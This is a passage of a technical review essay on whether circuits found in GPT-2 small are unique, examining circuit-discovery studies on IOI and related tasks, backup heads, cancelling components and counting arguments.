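Random circuits agree at large sizes because any random draw of 1,000 edges contains much the same mix of layers, so the rule always gives the same statement. Ten random edges can easily fall mostly in one part of the network, so the statement can change from one draw to the next.

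The within-size average is weighted toward sizes with many circuits, because it counts pairs and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of circuits. Pairs of 10-edge circuits make up about 53% of the same-size pairs and about 87% of the disagreements among them. These circuits may not perform the task at all. Mahale reports that accuracy rises with size from 0.51 to 0.95, and guessing between two names would give about 0.5. If the 10-edge circuits are only guessing, we can learn little from their disagreements about how the model solves IOI.

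When circuit size is held fixed and left out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differ, which is above the threshold Mahale registered in advance. The same lopsidedness must affect this figure. The middle of the table, between 500 and 2,000 edges, is stronger evidence. About half of the pairs there lead to different statements, while random circuits of those sizes nearly always lead to the same one. That range contains 928 circuits, or 12% of the total.

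### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Different edges could still produce the same behaviour, so Mahale compared the circuits prompt by prompt, recording whether each one got the answer right. On average, two circuits had the same result on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} ,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale found 0.015. Two circuits were right about equally often, but knowing which prompts one of them got right said almost nothing about the other. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits are not interchangeable, against the view that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* puts in its title.

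Low kappa is expected for small circuits, because their accuracy is at the level of guessing and guesses by two circuits should be unrelated. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 at the larger sizes, where the circuits do the task. This shows that their errors are unrelated, but they could still reach their right answers in the same way. For example, if two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and fail on different ones, they agree on 90 prompts. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. The two circuits could still share their whole main mechanism and differ only in a few minor edges that change the answers to the hardest prompts.

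Mahale had also predicted that the statements would differ more than the circuits' behaviour. In the pooled data, 73.2% of circuit pairs give different statements, while two circuits behave differently on 39.7% of prompts. This gap of 0.334 exceeds the registered minimum of 0.10. When circuits of the same size are compared, the gap is below that minimum at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six. Mahale reports both results and says the pooled one would mislead on its own. Even at fixed size, the gap is hard to interpret because one rate counts pairs of circuits and the other counts prompts.

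### One question or many?

A multiverse analysis measures uncertainty about an answer only if every run addresses the same question. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe a multiverse analysis in social science whose results varied widely. A critic re-examined it and found that much of the variation came from models that were no longer justified once it was clear what they were meant to estimate. Short and colleagues similarly distinguish defensible analyses from equivalent ones. In their example, one researcher scores a behavioural task by the proportion of correct answers and another uses a measure corrected for response bias. Both scores are standard, but they measure different things.

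This objection applies to Mahale's grid, because the metric, the ablation rule and the corrupted prompt all help to define the task. Some of the 73.2% is therefore disagreement between circuits that are correct answers to different questions. Fixing the metric removes only part of that disagreement. Estimating how much disagreement would remain for a single question requires fixing all three settings and the circuit size at once.

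This objection may not matter much for Mahale's purpose, though. Rohrer and colleagues accept that a multiverse can reasonably mix questions when it is meant to critique what researchers might do. The law requires a description of how the system reaches its decisions but doesn't specify which metric defines a decision. Two providers who unknowingly answer different questions would still file contradictory documents.

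However, neither the 73.2% nor the 41.1% is a probability. Rohrer and colleagues warn that readers tend to mistake the most frequent result in a multiverse for the most likely one. Mahale's grid gives obscure and popular combinations of settings equal weight, but analysts often keep the software's defaults, so two analysts would probably agree more often than two specifications drawn at random. The narrow confidence interval around the 73.2%, from 72.5% to 73.8%, doesn't account for uncertainty about which settings analysts would choose.

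The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. The study uses only settings the library offers, which exclude optimal ablation, and one of the library's seven discovery objectives failed to run on IOI. These missing settings don't make the measured $F$ a lower bound, although Mahale says they do. If every circuit found with optimal ablation led to the most common statement, adding those circuits would lower $F$.

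### Joint variation on Greater-Than

Méloux and colleagues also varied the type of resampling, the way scores are combined, the intervention, the score and the pruning together, on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. They compared 125 of the resulting circuits and found that no method consistently produced circuits that were more alike than those from other methods.

Their edge counts, from a larger set of 330 circuits, look more stable than Mahale's overlaps. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. The published frequencies imply an average of at least 57 edges per circuit, and 330 random circuits of that size would contain about 14,000 different edges. The circuits therefore drew their edges from a small common pool. They still varied a lot, with about half of the 464 edges appearing in fewer than 10% of circuits. The paper reports seven edges in over 80% of circuits,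 although its own list of frequencies contains only four. The most common edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%.

All of these searches used EAP or one of its variants, which may partly explain the small pool and probably also kept the circuits closer in size. Counting how often each edge appears can also reveal a few edges that recur in nearly every circuit, even when the average overlap between pairs of circuits is low.

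## Finding different circuits that score equally well

Two circuits can overlap little because their searches used different settings, or because one of them doesn't do the task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues ruled out both explanations by keeping the task, metric and ablation rule fixed and searching for a second accurate circuit that avoids the edges of the first. They conclude that a language model has many structurally distinct mechanisms for a single task, but their measurements support a narrower claim.

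### A definition of non-uniqueness

Let $m(C)$ be the accuracy of circuit $C$ on a task and $m(G)$ the accuracy of the full model. Chen and colleagues count a circuit as faithful if

$$m(C) \ge m(G) - \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest drop in accuracy they tolerate. A task shows non-uniqueness if two different sets of edges both pass. This is a weak condition, because adding one idle edge to a passing circuit produces a second one. Strong non-uniqueness also requires a Jaccard index of at most $\tau$, with $\tau$ far below 1.

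Even the strong version of the definition, as written, is easy to satisfy. The full graph always passes, and its Jaccard index with a 300-edge circuit is 300/32,491, or 0.009. The definition is only informative when both circuits are small and similar in size, as they are in the paper's experiments and in the theorem meant to explain why such circuits exist.

In most of the experiments, Yu and colleagues look for what they call sheaves. A sheaf is a circuit that does the task when every edge outside it carries zero, so corrupted or average values can't contribute to its performance. They argue that zeros are better because patched values stay too close to the originals. On IOI, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between an edge's values on clean and corrupted prompts, where 1 means the same direction.

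However, high similarity doesn't show that the edge still carries the answer. Suppose an edge carries a constant 10 in one direction and either +0.5 for "Mary" or −0.5 for "John" in another. Swapping the names reverses the second signal, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is still 0.995. Zero ablation is a different test from patching, and the high similarity doesn't show that it is a better one.

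### Searching with an overlap penalty

The search extends DiscoGP, the mask-learning method. Each edge $e$ has a trainable number $l_e$, and the mask keeps the edge with probability $p_e = \sigma(l_e)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A training step has three parts:

1. The program adds random noise to each $l_e$ and rounds the result to a mask of 0 or 1.
2. It runs the model twice, once with only the kept edges and once with only the others.
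3. It computes the loss and adjusts every $l_e$ by gradient descent, treating the rounding as if it had a slope of 1.

The loss keeps DiscoGP's three terms, for fidelity, completeness and sparsity, and adds a fourth for overlap. The first two are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} = -\sum_x \log p_C(\hat y \mid x), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\sum_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K} \log p_{G \setminus C}(y_k \mid x) .$$

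Here $\hat y$ is the full model's answer on prompt $x$, $p_C$ is the circuit's output probability, $p_{G \setminus C}$ is the output probability of the model without the circuit, and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the possible answers. The completeness term is smallest when the rest of the model is undecided, with "Mary" and "John" equally likely. The new overlap term is

$$\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} p_e ,$$

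where $R$ contains the edges that earlier runs selected and $\lambda_o$ sets the strength of the penalty. A new edge still costs $\lambda_s/|E|$, but a previously used one costs $(\lambda_s + \lambda_o)/|E|$.

The overlap penalty breaks ties that sparsity alone leaves unresolved. In the earlier example, either edge A or edge B was enough for the task, and each kept edge added 0.1 to the loss. If the first run kept A and the overlap penalty is 0.05, keeping A in the second run adds 0.15 to the loss, while keeping B still adds 0.1, so the second run should keep B. But if the task fails without A, and that failure adds 1 to the loss, the second run should keep A despite the penalty. An edge that runs keep selecting despite the penalty is therefore either hard to replace or hard for the optimiser to avoid.

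### Two circuits for IOI and other tasks

For IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues present two circuits with 100% accuracy, circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either circuit, a Jaccard index of 0.041. This appears to be the least overlapping pair that the search produced. In a separate series of 20 runs with the penalty, the first two circuits share 213 of 1,654 edges, an index of 0.129.

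The paper describes 4.1% as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about

$$\frac{1{,}158 \times 1{,}289}{32{,}491} \approx 46$$

edges, give or take 6 or 7. The real circuits share about twice as many, which is far outside the random range. Still, more than nine tenths of each circuit's edges are absent from the other.

The circuits overlap much more in their nodes, with a Jaccard index of 0.642. Much of that overlap follows from their size, because A uses 68% of the nodes and B uses 73%, and two random sets that large would have an index of about 0.54. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the components. The edges they share are mostly in the early layers.

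The table compares IOI with four other tasks. In the agreement tasks, the model completes "Margaret is describing" with "herself" instead of "himself", "Ruth wasn't discussing" with "herself" instead of "themselves", and "This woman sees these" with "eyes" instead of "eye". The chance column uses the actual circuit sizes for IOI and the average size of the penalised circuits for the other tasks.

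| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 0.041 | 0.185 | 0.019 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 0.110 | 0.213 | 0.016 |
| Gender of pronoun | 96.0%, 95.3% | 0.062 | 0.210 | 0.012 |
| Number of pronoun | 98.0%, 91.3% | 0.053 | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| Number of noun | 100%, 96.2% | 0.058 | 0.228 | 0.007 |

Outside IOI, the overlap is roughly five to nine times the chance level, so "close to chance" is harder to defend. The penalty can also lower accuracy. For the number of a pronoun, the second circuit gets 91.3% with the penalty, while both circuits get about 99% without it. IOI is the clearest example of two circuits that score equally well.

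### Can both circuits be complete?

Chen and colleagues describe such circuits as faithful, sparse and complete. A complete circuit originally meant one that contains everything the model uses for the task, and two largely separate circuits can't both be complete in that sense. Chen and colleagues instead remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the model fails. Both circuits pass this test, because accuracy falls to 46.2% without A and 45.8% without B.

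These results are hard to reconcile with A and B being independent mechanisms. The model without A still contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, so if B were a separate working route to the answer, the model should still do well. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or B works only when the other 30,000 or so edges are ablated. In the second case, B can do the task in isolation but may contribute little to the answer when the whole model runs.

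The paper says that its alternative circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. But the accuracy test zeroes more than 95% of the edges, so it can't show what those circuits do in normal operation.

### What twenty runs have in common

With only two runs, a stable core is hard to tell from chance overlap, so Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times per task, both with the overlap penalty and with only the random seed changing.

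| Task | Penalty | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one | Average edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | No | 20 | 6,560 | 987 | 99.95% |
| IOI | Yes | 11 | 7,382 | 929 | 99.59% |
| Docstring | No | 39 | 6,719 | 1,101 | 99.61% |
| Docstring | Yes | 18 | 7,314 | 1,000 | 99.04% |
| Number of pronoun | No | 26 | 4,531 | 719 | 96.40% |
| Number of pronoun | Yes | 10 | 4,890 | 621 | 95.00% |
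| Number of noun | No | 17 | 3,134 | 489 | 96.73% |
| Number of noun | Yes | 17 | 3,440 | 431 | 95.11% |

The paper calls these intersections negligible and says the runs don't converge on a common core. For IOI with the penalty, it reports a ratio of 0.15%, which is the 11 edges common to all runs divided by the 7,382 found in at least one. This ratio will fall as runs are added, even if they all share a fixed core. The number of common edges reached 11 at the sixteenth run and stayed there, while the total grew from 6,732 to 7,382.

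All 20 circuits share 11 edges, which can't be a coincidence. If each run had drawn its edges at random, the expected number common to all 20 would be about $10^{-26}$. The circuits also use a limited pool of edges. Twenty random sets of the same size would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the 20 circuits did.

An intersection over 20 runs also leaves out edges that appear in most runs but not all. An edge that each run keeps with probability 0.9 has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. The table therefore can't show how many edges appear in 18 or 19 runs, and a list of edge frequencies would describe the core better.

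The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, where all 20 penalised IOI circuits shared 39 edges. Those circuits had over 2,000 edges each and an average accuracy of only about 80%, so they are weaker examples of equally good circuits.

The best evidence for a core comes from the paper's own follow-up. Chen and colleagues took the edges common to all the IOI circuits, kept those on a path from input to output, and ran them alone with everything else set to zero. With only 11 edges left, accuracy was still above 90%. The other 900 or so edges in each circuit together add less than 10 percentage points. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues call the recurring edges "essentially indispensable", which is at odds with the paper's main argument.

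The circuits this search finds share a core of a few edges, and most of their accuracy depends on it. They look almost disjoint because the index counts every edge equally. The overlap doesn't establish whether the core is also central to how GPT-2 small does IOI.

### A circuit with three edges

The three-edge circuit mentioned earlier, with its accuracy of 86.7%, came from an exhaustive search within these 11 edges. Its edges form a single path:

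- from the input embeddings to the MLP block in layer 0
- from that block to the value input of head 10.7
- from head 10.7 to the output

Removing these three edges from the penalised circuits lowers their average accuracy to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. A search that has to avoid the edges succeeds only on the easier task, where the prompts are all ABBA or all BABA.

Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because it is one of the IOI circuit's two negative name movers, which normally work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that such heads help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. Yet here head 10.7 produces the right answer 86.7% of the time.

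The missing edges suggest an explanation. The head's query and key inputs are both zero, so it has no information about where to look and should attend equally to every position. It then reads "John" twice and "Mary" once. If it lowers the logit of each name it reads, "John" falls further. With $n$ tokens in the prompt, and $w_M$ and $w_J$ for how strongly the head suppresses each name, the logit difference is roughly

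$$\ell(\text{Mary}) - \ell(\text{John}) \approx \frac{2w_J - w_M}{n} .$$

The circuit gives the right answer unless the head suppresses "Mary" more than twice as strongly as "John". This could explain why it fails on the other 13.3% of prompts.

If this explanation is right, the three edges solve IOI by counting names, without the heads that detect the repetition and steer attention away from "John". Adding a second "Mary" to the prompt could test this. The full model might still use the structure of the sentence, but the three-edge circuit should drop to about 50%.

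### Cutting the path

Chen and colleagues also removed every combination of the three edges from the full model. Removing any one edge leaves accuracy at 99.8% or 99.9%. Removing any two lowers it to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three lowers it to 31.2%. They infer that no edge within the three-edge circuit is individually necessary. But they kept the rest of the model intact when they removed these edges. In the three-edge circuit by itself, removing any edge disconnects the input from the output.

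The numbers are unexpected for a serial path, because one cut stops the path's signal completely and a second cut can't stop it any further. The second cut must matter because these edges also carry something else.

Accuracy could hide part of the effect of a cut. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and each cut lowers it by 2.5. One cut leaves 1.5, which still counts as correct, but a second leaves −1, which counts as wrong. This would explain why single cuts look harmless. A third cut should then do more damage, but it changes accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

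The drop in accuracy is also puzzling. An accuracy of 31% is well below chance, so the damaged model tends to score the repeated name higher. Cutting the second and third edges affects only head 10.7, a negative name mover, and earlier studies found that ablating a negative name mover raises the logit difference. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Until someone repeats the experiment and reports the logit differences, the table is weak evidence about which edges the model needs.

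### Is two-way accuracy too easy?

To pass the IOI test, a model only has to give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small passes on 99.1% of 100,000 prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI, probably because it requires the right name to be more probable than every other token. A circuit that always ranks the right name above the other name could score much lower under this stricter rule.

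If the three-edge circuit does count names, then a crude procedure can score well. Many different subgraphs could implement such a procedure, so more subgraphs should pass a lenient test than a strict one. This fits the earlier comparison of losses, in which circuits overlapped more when they had to match the model's whole output.

The choice of prompts makes the test even easier. Chen and colleagues kept only prompts that the full model answers correctly. The fidelity term rewards a subgraph for matching the model's answer, which on these prompts is always the correct name. The search therefore rewards a subgraph for solving IOI, even if it does so differently from the model.

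### Does the model use the circuits that the search finds?

Because a search can switch 32,491 edges on or off, it might build a subgraph that does the task from parts that the model uses for something else. Head 10.7 may be an example, since it helps the right answer in the three-edge circuit but normally hurts it in the full model.

In the paper's defense, removing the circuits lowers accuracy to about 46%, which shows that the model depends on something in each circuit. But the training loss explicitly rewards that drop, and removing the three core edges is enough to break the model, so the result is weak evidence about the hundreds of edges that differ between circuits.

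As a control, the same program could search for sparse circuits that answer "John" on ordinary IOI prompts, which GPT-2 small almost never does. If it found accurate ones, the search could construct behavior that the full model doesn't normally show, so a circuit's high accuracy in isolation would be poor evidence that the model uses it.

### Testing circuits on the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains the model should also reproduce its errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this on IOI with 10,000 prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and all 884 that it gets wrong. For each group, they measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

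| Circuit | Size | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | About 264 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's errors. All four circuits reproduce fewer, because they mostly predict the right name where the model predicts the wrong one. The hand-found circuit still has a faithfulness of 0.956 on average logit difference, because the model's errors are too rare to affect the average much.

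Errors tend to have small margins, so a small disturbance could flip them. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that had equally small margins, and circuits still matched the model less often on errors in every IOI setting. Giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. On the docstring task, however, an EAP-IG circuit matched slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the right answers (65.6%).

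A circuit can fail to reproduce a model's errors because it leaves out the parts of the model that produce them. Zhang and colleagues started from the hand-found circuit, searched for attention heads to restore at particular token positions, and added 63 head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%, and biasing the circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%.

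Many of the newly reproduced errors depended on the object in the sentence, an influence that a circuit solving IOI from the names alone would miss. Some restored heads carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Replacing that information with what the heads read from "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 errors.

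Edge Pruning is the closest of the four methods to the overlap-penalised search, since both learn a mask. Its loss rewards copying the model's whole output, even when the model is wrong, but it reproduced only 11.4% of the model's errors. The overlap-penalised search did less to encourage copying errors, because the model made none on its prompts. Its circuits may well reproduce no more of them, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither those circuits nor zero ablation.

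A natural next test would be to run circuits A and B on prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. If both repeated most of the model's mistakes, they would be much harder to dismiss as shortcuts, although Zhang and colleagues consider matching the model's errors necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. If both gave the right name instead, their equal scores would show that GPT-2 small contains at least two subgraphs that can solve IOI, but not that it uses either of them.

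## Why several subgraphs can pass the same test

GPT-2 small contains at least two subgraphs that solve every IOI prompt they were tested on but share only 4% of their edges. Several explanations are possible, and more than one could be true at once. Some components may duplicate each other, and others may cancel out. With 32,491 edges, there are also so many possible subgraphs that some are bound to give the same answers. Finally, the test may be too easy to pass. Each explanation is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

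### Redundant heads and the direction of patching

Noising can miss a redundant edge that denoising finds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues) distinguishes three relations between edges and names them after logic gates. In the table, the logit difference is 4 when both heads work and 0 when neither does.

| Relation between two heads | Noise one head in the clean run | Denoise one head in the corrupted run | Direction that finds both |
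|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 4 stays 4 | 0 becomes 4 | Denoising |
| AND: both are necessary | 4 becomes 0 | 0 stays 0 | Noising |
| ADDER: their effects add up | 4 becomes 2 | 0 becomes 2 | Either |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues used this pattern to label edges in GPT-2 small. They ran a noising search and a denoising search on IOI, then labelled edges AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising found them, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed either one or two edges leading into the same node. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, but that partly follows from the labelling, because the noising search had left OR edges out.

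The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will contain ADDER edges that the other lacks, and these will look like AND edges. Keeping the two circuits equal in size reduces this problem, though an edge near either cut-off could still get the wrong label.

Most searches use noising, so they lose edges at OR gates. ACDC and mask-learning methods keep part of each OR gate, but methods that take a single gradient miss it entirely because the gradient is 0 on the clean run. A smooth version of the gate, $a + b - ab$, has slope $1 - b$ with respect to $a$, and $b = 1$ on the clean run.

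A circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate to reproduce the output, so every OR gate multiplies the number of equally small circuits that pass. Ten separate gates with two inputs each would give $2^{10}$, or 1,024, such circuits.

The two IOI circuits can't simply be alternatives in an OR gate, though, because removing either one makes the model fail. A shared part could explain this. Suppose a task needs one particular edge plus either of two separate ten-edge routes. Each route with the shared edge forms an 11-edge circuit, and the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 1/21, or about 0.05. Both circuits give the right answer every time, but removing either one breaks the model because that removes the shared edge.

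This fits what we know about the two IOI circuits, but it remains a guess. We could test it by removing only the edges unique to the first circuit. If the guess is right, the model should keep working, then fail once we also remove the edges unique to the second.

### Backup heads

In self-repair, a head changes what it does when another one fails, whereas both heads in an OR gate are always active. The IOI circuit has three primary name movers and eight backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three primaries lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups roughly triple their direct contribution. When they removed the primaries but held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

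A faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit. If the circuit contains the backup heads but not the primary heads, the test ablates the primary heads, which activates the backup heads through self-repair. The circuit could therefore pass the test even though its backup heads contribute much less when the whole model is running.

Ablating one head at a time can't reliably find backups. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are not, and let $a$ be 1 when the backup is present and 0 when it is ablated. Suppose the logit difference is

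$$4\,[\,q + (1 - q)\,a\,].$$

With the primaries present, the result is 4 whatever the value of $a$, and its slope with respect to $a$ is 0. An irrelevant head, which does nothing, gives the same two values. When the primaries are removed, ablating the backup lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, while ablating the irrelevant head changes nothing. Gong and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that a head's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant head.

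Denoising may not find backups either. It would find the backup in this example, where the backup always carries the answer and the rest of the model doesn't use it until the primaries fail. But the real backups write much less of the answer while the primaries are working, so restoring their clean outputs would restore only part of what they contribute when the primaries fail.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ablates every candidate head twice, once with the primaries present and once without them. If $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating the heads in $M$, and $S$ is the set of primaries, head $u$ gets the score

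$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, weighted by the clean model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0, and one that matters more after the primaries fail gets a positive score.

The method was tested on the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not primaries. Eight of these heads are known backups. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

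| Replacement for an ablated head | AUC, single ablation | AUC, conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Activation drawn from the same prompts | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random noise with matching mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

Conditional co-ablation did much better under every rule, and its results varied less between rules. The improvement depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at a similar depth to the primaries whose removal did about as much damage. When they removed these sets instead of the primaries, the AUC was only about 0.40.

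Conditional co-ablation is less precise than its high AUC suggests. Only four of its eight top-ranked heads are known backups, and researchers must already know the primary heads to use it. A much simpler method, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the primary heads in the intact model, reached an AUC of 0.93. So although single ablation fails to find the backup heads, conditional co-ablation is not the only method that can.

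Gong and colleagues argue that the simpler method picks heads whose causal role is less similar to that of the known backup heads. They removed each method's top eight heads along with the primary heads, then compared the result with removing the known backups and the primary heads. The logit difference was off by 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.79 for the simpler method. This is weak support, because eight random heads were off by only 1.24. The KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution, is stronger evidence. It was 0.17 for conditional co-ablation and 0.47 for both the simpler method and the random heads.

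The score correlates less strongly with measured repair outside the known IOI backups. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, the rank correlation was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12.

The experiment also shows that a circuit can match the model in normal operation but not after damage. When the primary heads were lost, the drop in logit difference differed by 0.47 between the full model and a circuit without the backup heads. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24. A test that only compares outputs on ordinary prompts would miss the gap.

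### Terms that cancel

Components can also look necessary because they cancel each other out. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three terms:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + x .$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so for $x$ between 0 and 1 each term has size $x$ and the output is $x$. The table gives the output after replacing terms with 0.

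| Terms removed | Output for $x$ between 0 and 1 | Same as the full network? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | No |
| Second | $2x$ | No |
| Third | 0 | No |
| First and second | $x$ | Yes |
| Second and third | $x$ | Yes |

In a greedy search that tries one removal at a time, every removal changes the output, so the search stops with all three terms, even though one would be enough. The last two rows leave two circuits that share no terms, the third term alone and the first term alone. They match the network equally well between 0 and 1, but at $x = -1$ the network and the third term both give −1, while the first term gives 0. Testing a wider range of inputs would therefore rule out the circuit with only the first term.

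Another of Hadad and colleagues' examples shows that "minimal" can mean several things. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1. Six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six results with XOR, and the other terms cancel, so it outputs $x_2$.

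Of the 64 subsets of these components, 16 give the right output for every input. The first three components form one such subset. It fails if any one of them is removed, but still passes if the second and third are removed together. Five of the 16 subsets fail whenever any component or group of components is removed. One is the first component alone, and the others are pairs such as the second and fourth. The search has a single answer only if it must find the passing subset with the fewest components, and finding that subset in a large network usually takes too much computation.

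Greedy pruning would avoid this problem if the faithfulness test were monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that under this condition, a greedy search ends with a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed without failing the test. Cancellation violates the condition: in the three-term example, the third term passes alone but fails when the first is added, because the output becomes $2x$.

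Monotonicity still doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. An OR gate satisfies it, and a greedy search keeps whichever head it visits last.

These examples require exact equality, and exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained language model. But most faithfulness tests tolerate some error, so approximate cancellation is enough. In GPT-2 small, the name movers and negative name movers have opposing effects on IOI. A circuit with strong name movers and strong negative name movers could have about the same logit difference as one with weaker name movers and no negative name movers.

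### Counting subgraphs

Even without duplicates or opposing heads, some subgraphs must produce nearly the same output because there are so many of them. Suppose 40 edges each add between 0 and 1 to a single output. They have about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ subsets of 20 edges, and each subset's total lies between 0 and 20, so at least two totals must be within $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of each other.

Near-coincidences are also common. If we divide the range from 0 to 20 into 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one interval must contain about 69 million subsets. Fewer than 25 million subsets share 16 or more edges with any given subset, so that interval must contain pairs that share at most 15 edges, which is a Jaccard index of 0.6 or less.

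*All Circuits Lead to Rome* proposes the "Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis", which holds that every task has several faithful circuits with low overlap, because the number of possible subgraphs grows combinatorially with the model's depth and width. The paper derives the hypothesis from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

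Applying the count to a real network requires further assumptions. One is local linearity, which means each edge has about the same effect whichever other edges are present, so effects can be summed. This is reasonable for small changes to a run, but running a 1,000-edge circuit means ablating 97% of GPT-2 small's edges. AND and OR gates violate the assumption.

The other assumption is a decision margin, meaning that the outputs are not too close to the point where the answer changes. Without this margin, two circuits with nearly equal outputs can give different answers. If the logit differences are 2.00 and 2.01, both circuits answer "Mary". If they are −0.005 and 0.005, the circuits disagree, although the gap is the same.

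The number of boxes grows with each prompt in the test. Matching to within 0.01 on two prompts requires $2{,}000^2$ boxes instead of 2,000, and with four prompts there are more boxes than subsets, so a match is no longer guaranteed. GPT-2 small has far more subsets, about $10^{1937}$ with 1,000 edges each, which by the same reasoning is enough to guarantee a match on nearly 390 prompts.

However, counting guarantees only that some subsets agree with each other, not that any of them match the full model. Suppose each of the 40 edges contributes 0.5. Every subset of 20 edges totals 10, so all $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ of them agree, but the full set totals 20, so none of them match it. If no contribution is negative, a subset matches the full model only if every edge it leaves out contributes zero. With negative contributions, a subset can also match because the contributions it leaves out cancel,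 but then the explanation depends on cancellation as well as counting.

The result is different if the test checks only the answer. If the model answers "Mary" whenever the total is above 5, any 11 of the 40 edges are enough to pass. There are 2.3 billion such circuits, and three of them can have no edges in common. Each has a total of 5.5 against the model's 20, so its faithfulness is about 0.28, but its accuracy is 100%. In this case, the wide margin between the model's total and the threshold is a better explanation for the number of passing circuits than the number of possible subsets.

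The margin also determines whether these circuits are sparse. If the total had to exceed 19 instead of 5, a circuit would need 39 of the 40 edges, and any two circuits would be almost identical. So counting alone doesn't explain why small circuits work.

Abundance also doesn't explain why the model fails without the edges that the two IOI circuits share. Removing one of the 11-edge circuits leaves a total of 14.5, so the model still answers "Mary". Abundance may explain why the IOI circuits differ in so many edges, but something else must make the shared edges essential.

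### Enumerating every circuit in a small network

In a large model, a search might return different circuits because the search is poor. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues avoided this problem by using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then ran each subgraph on its own, with the other neurons and connections removed.

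Researchers found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer in a network with only 18 connections. Those connections can form at most 262,144 subsets, so perfect circuits were rare, even though there were many of them. Some presumably differ only by a part that has no effect.

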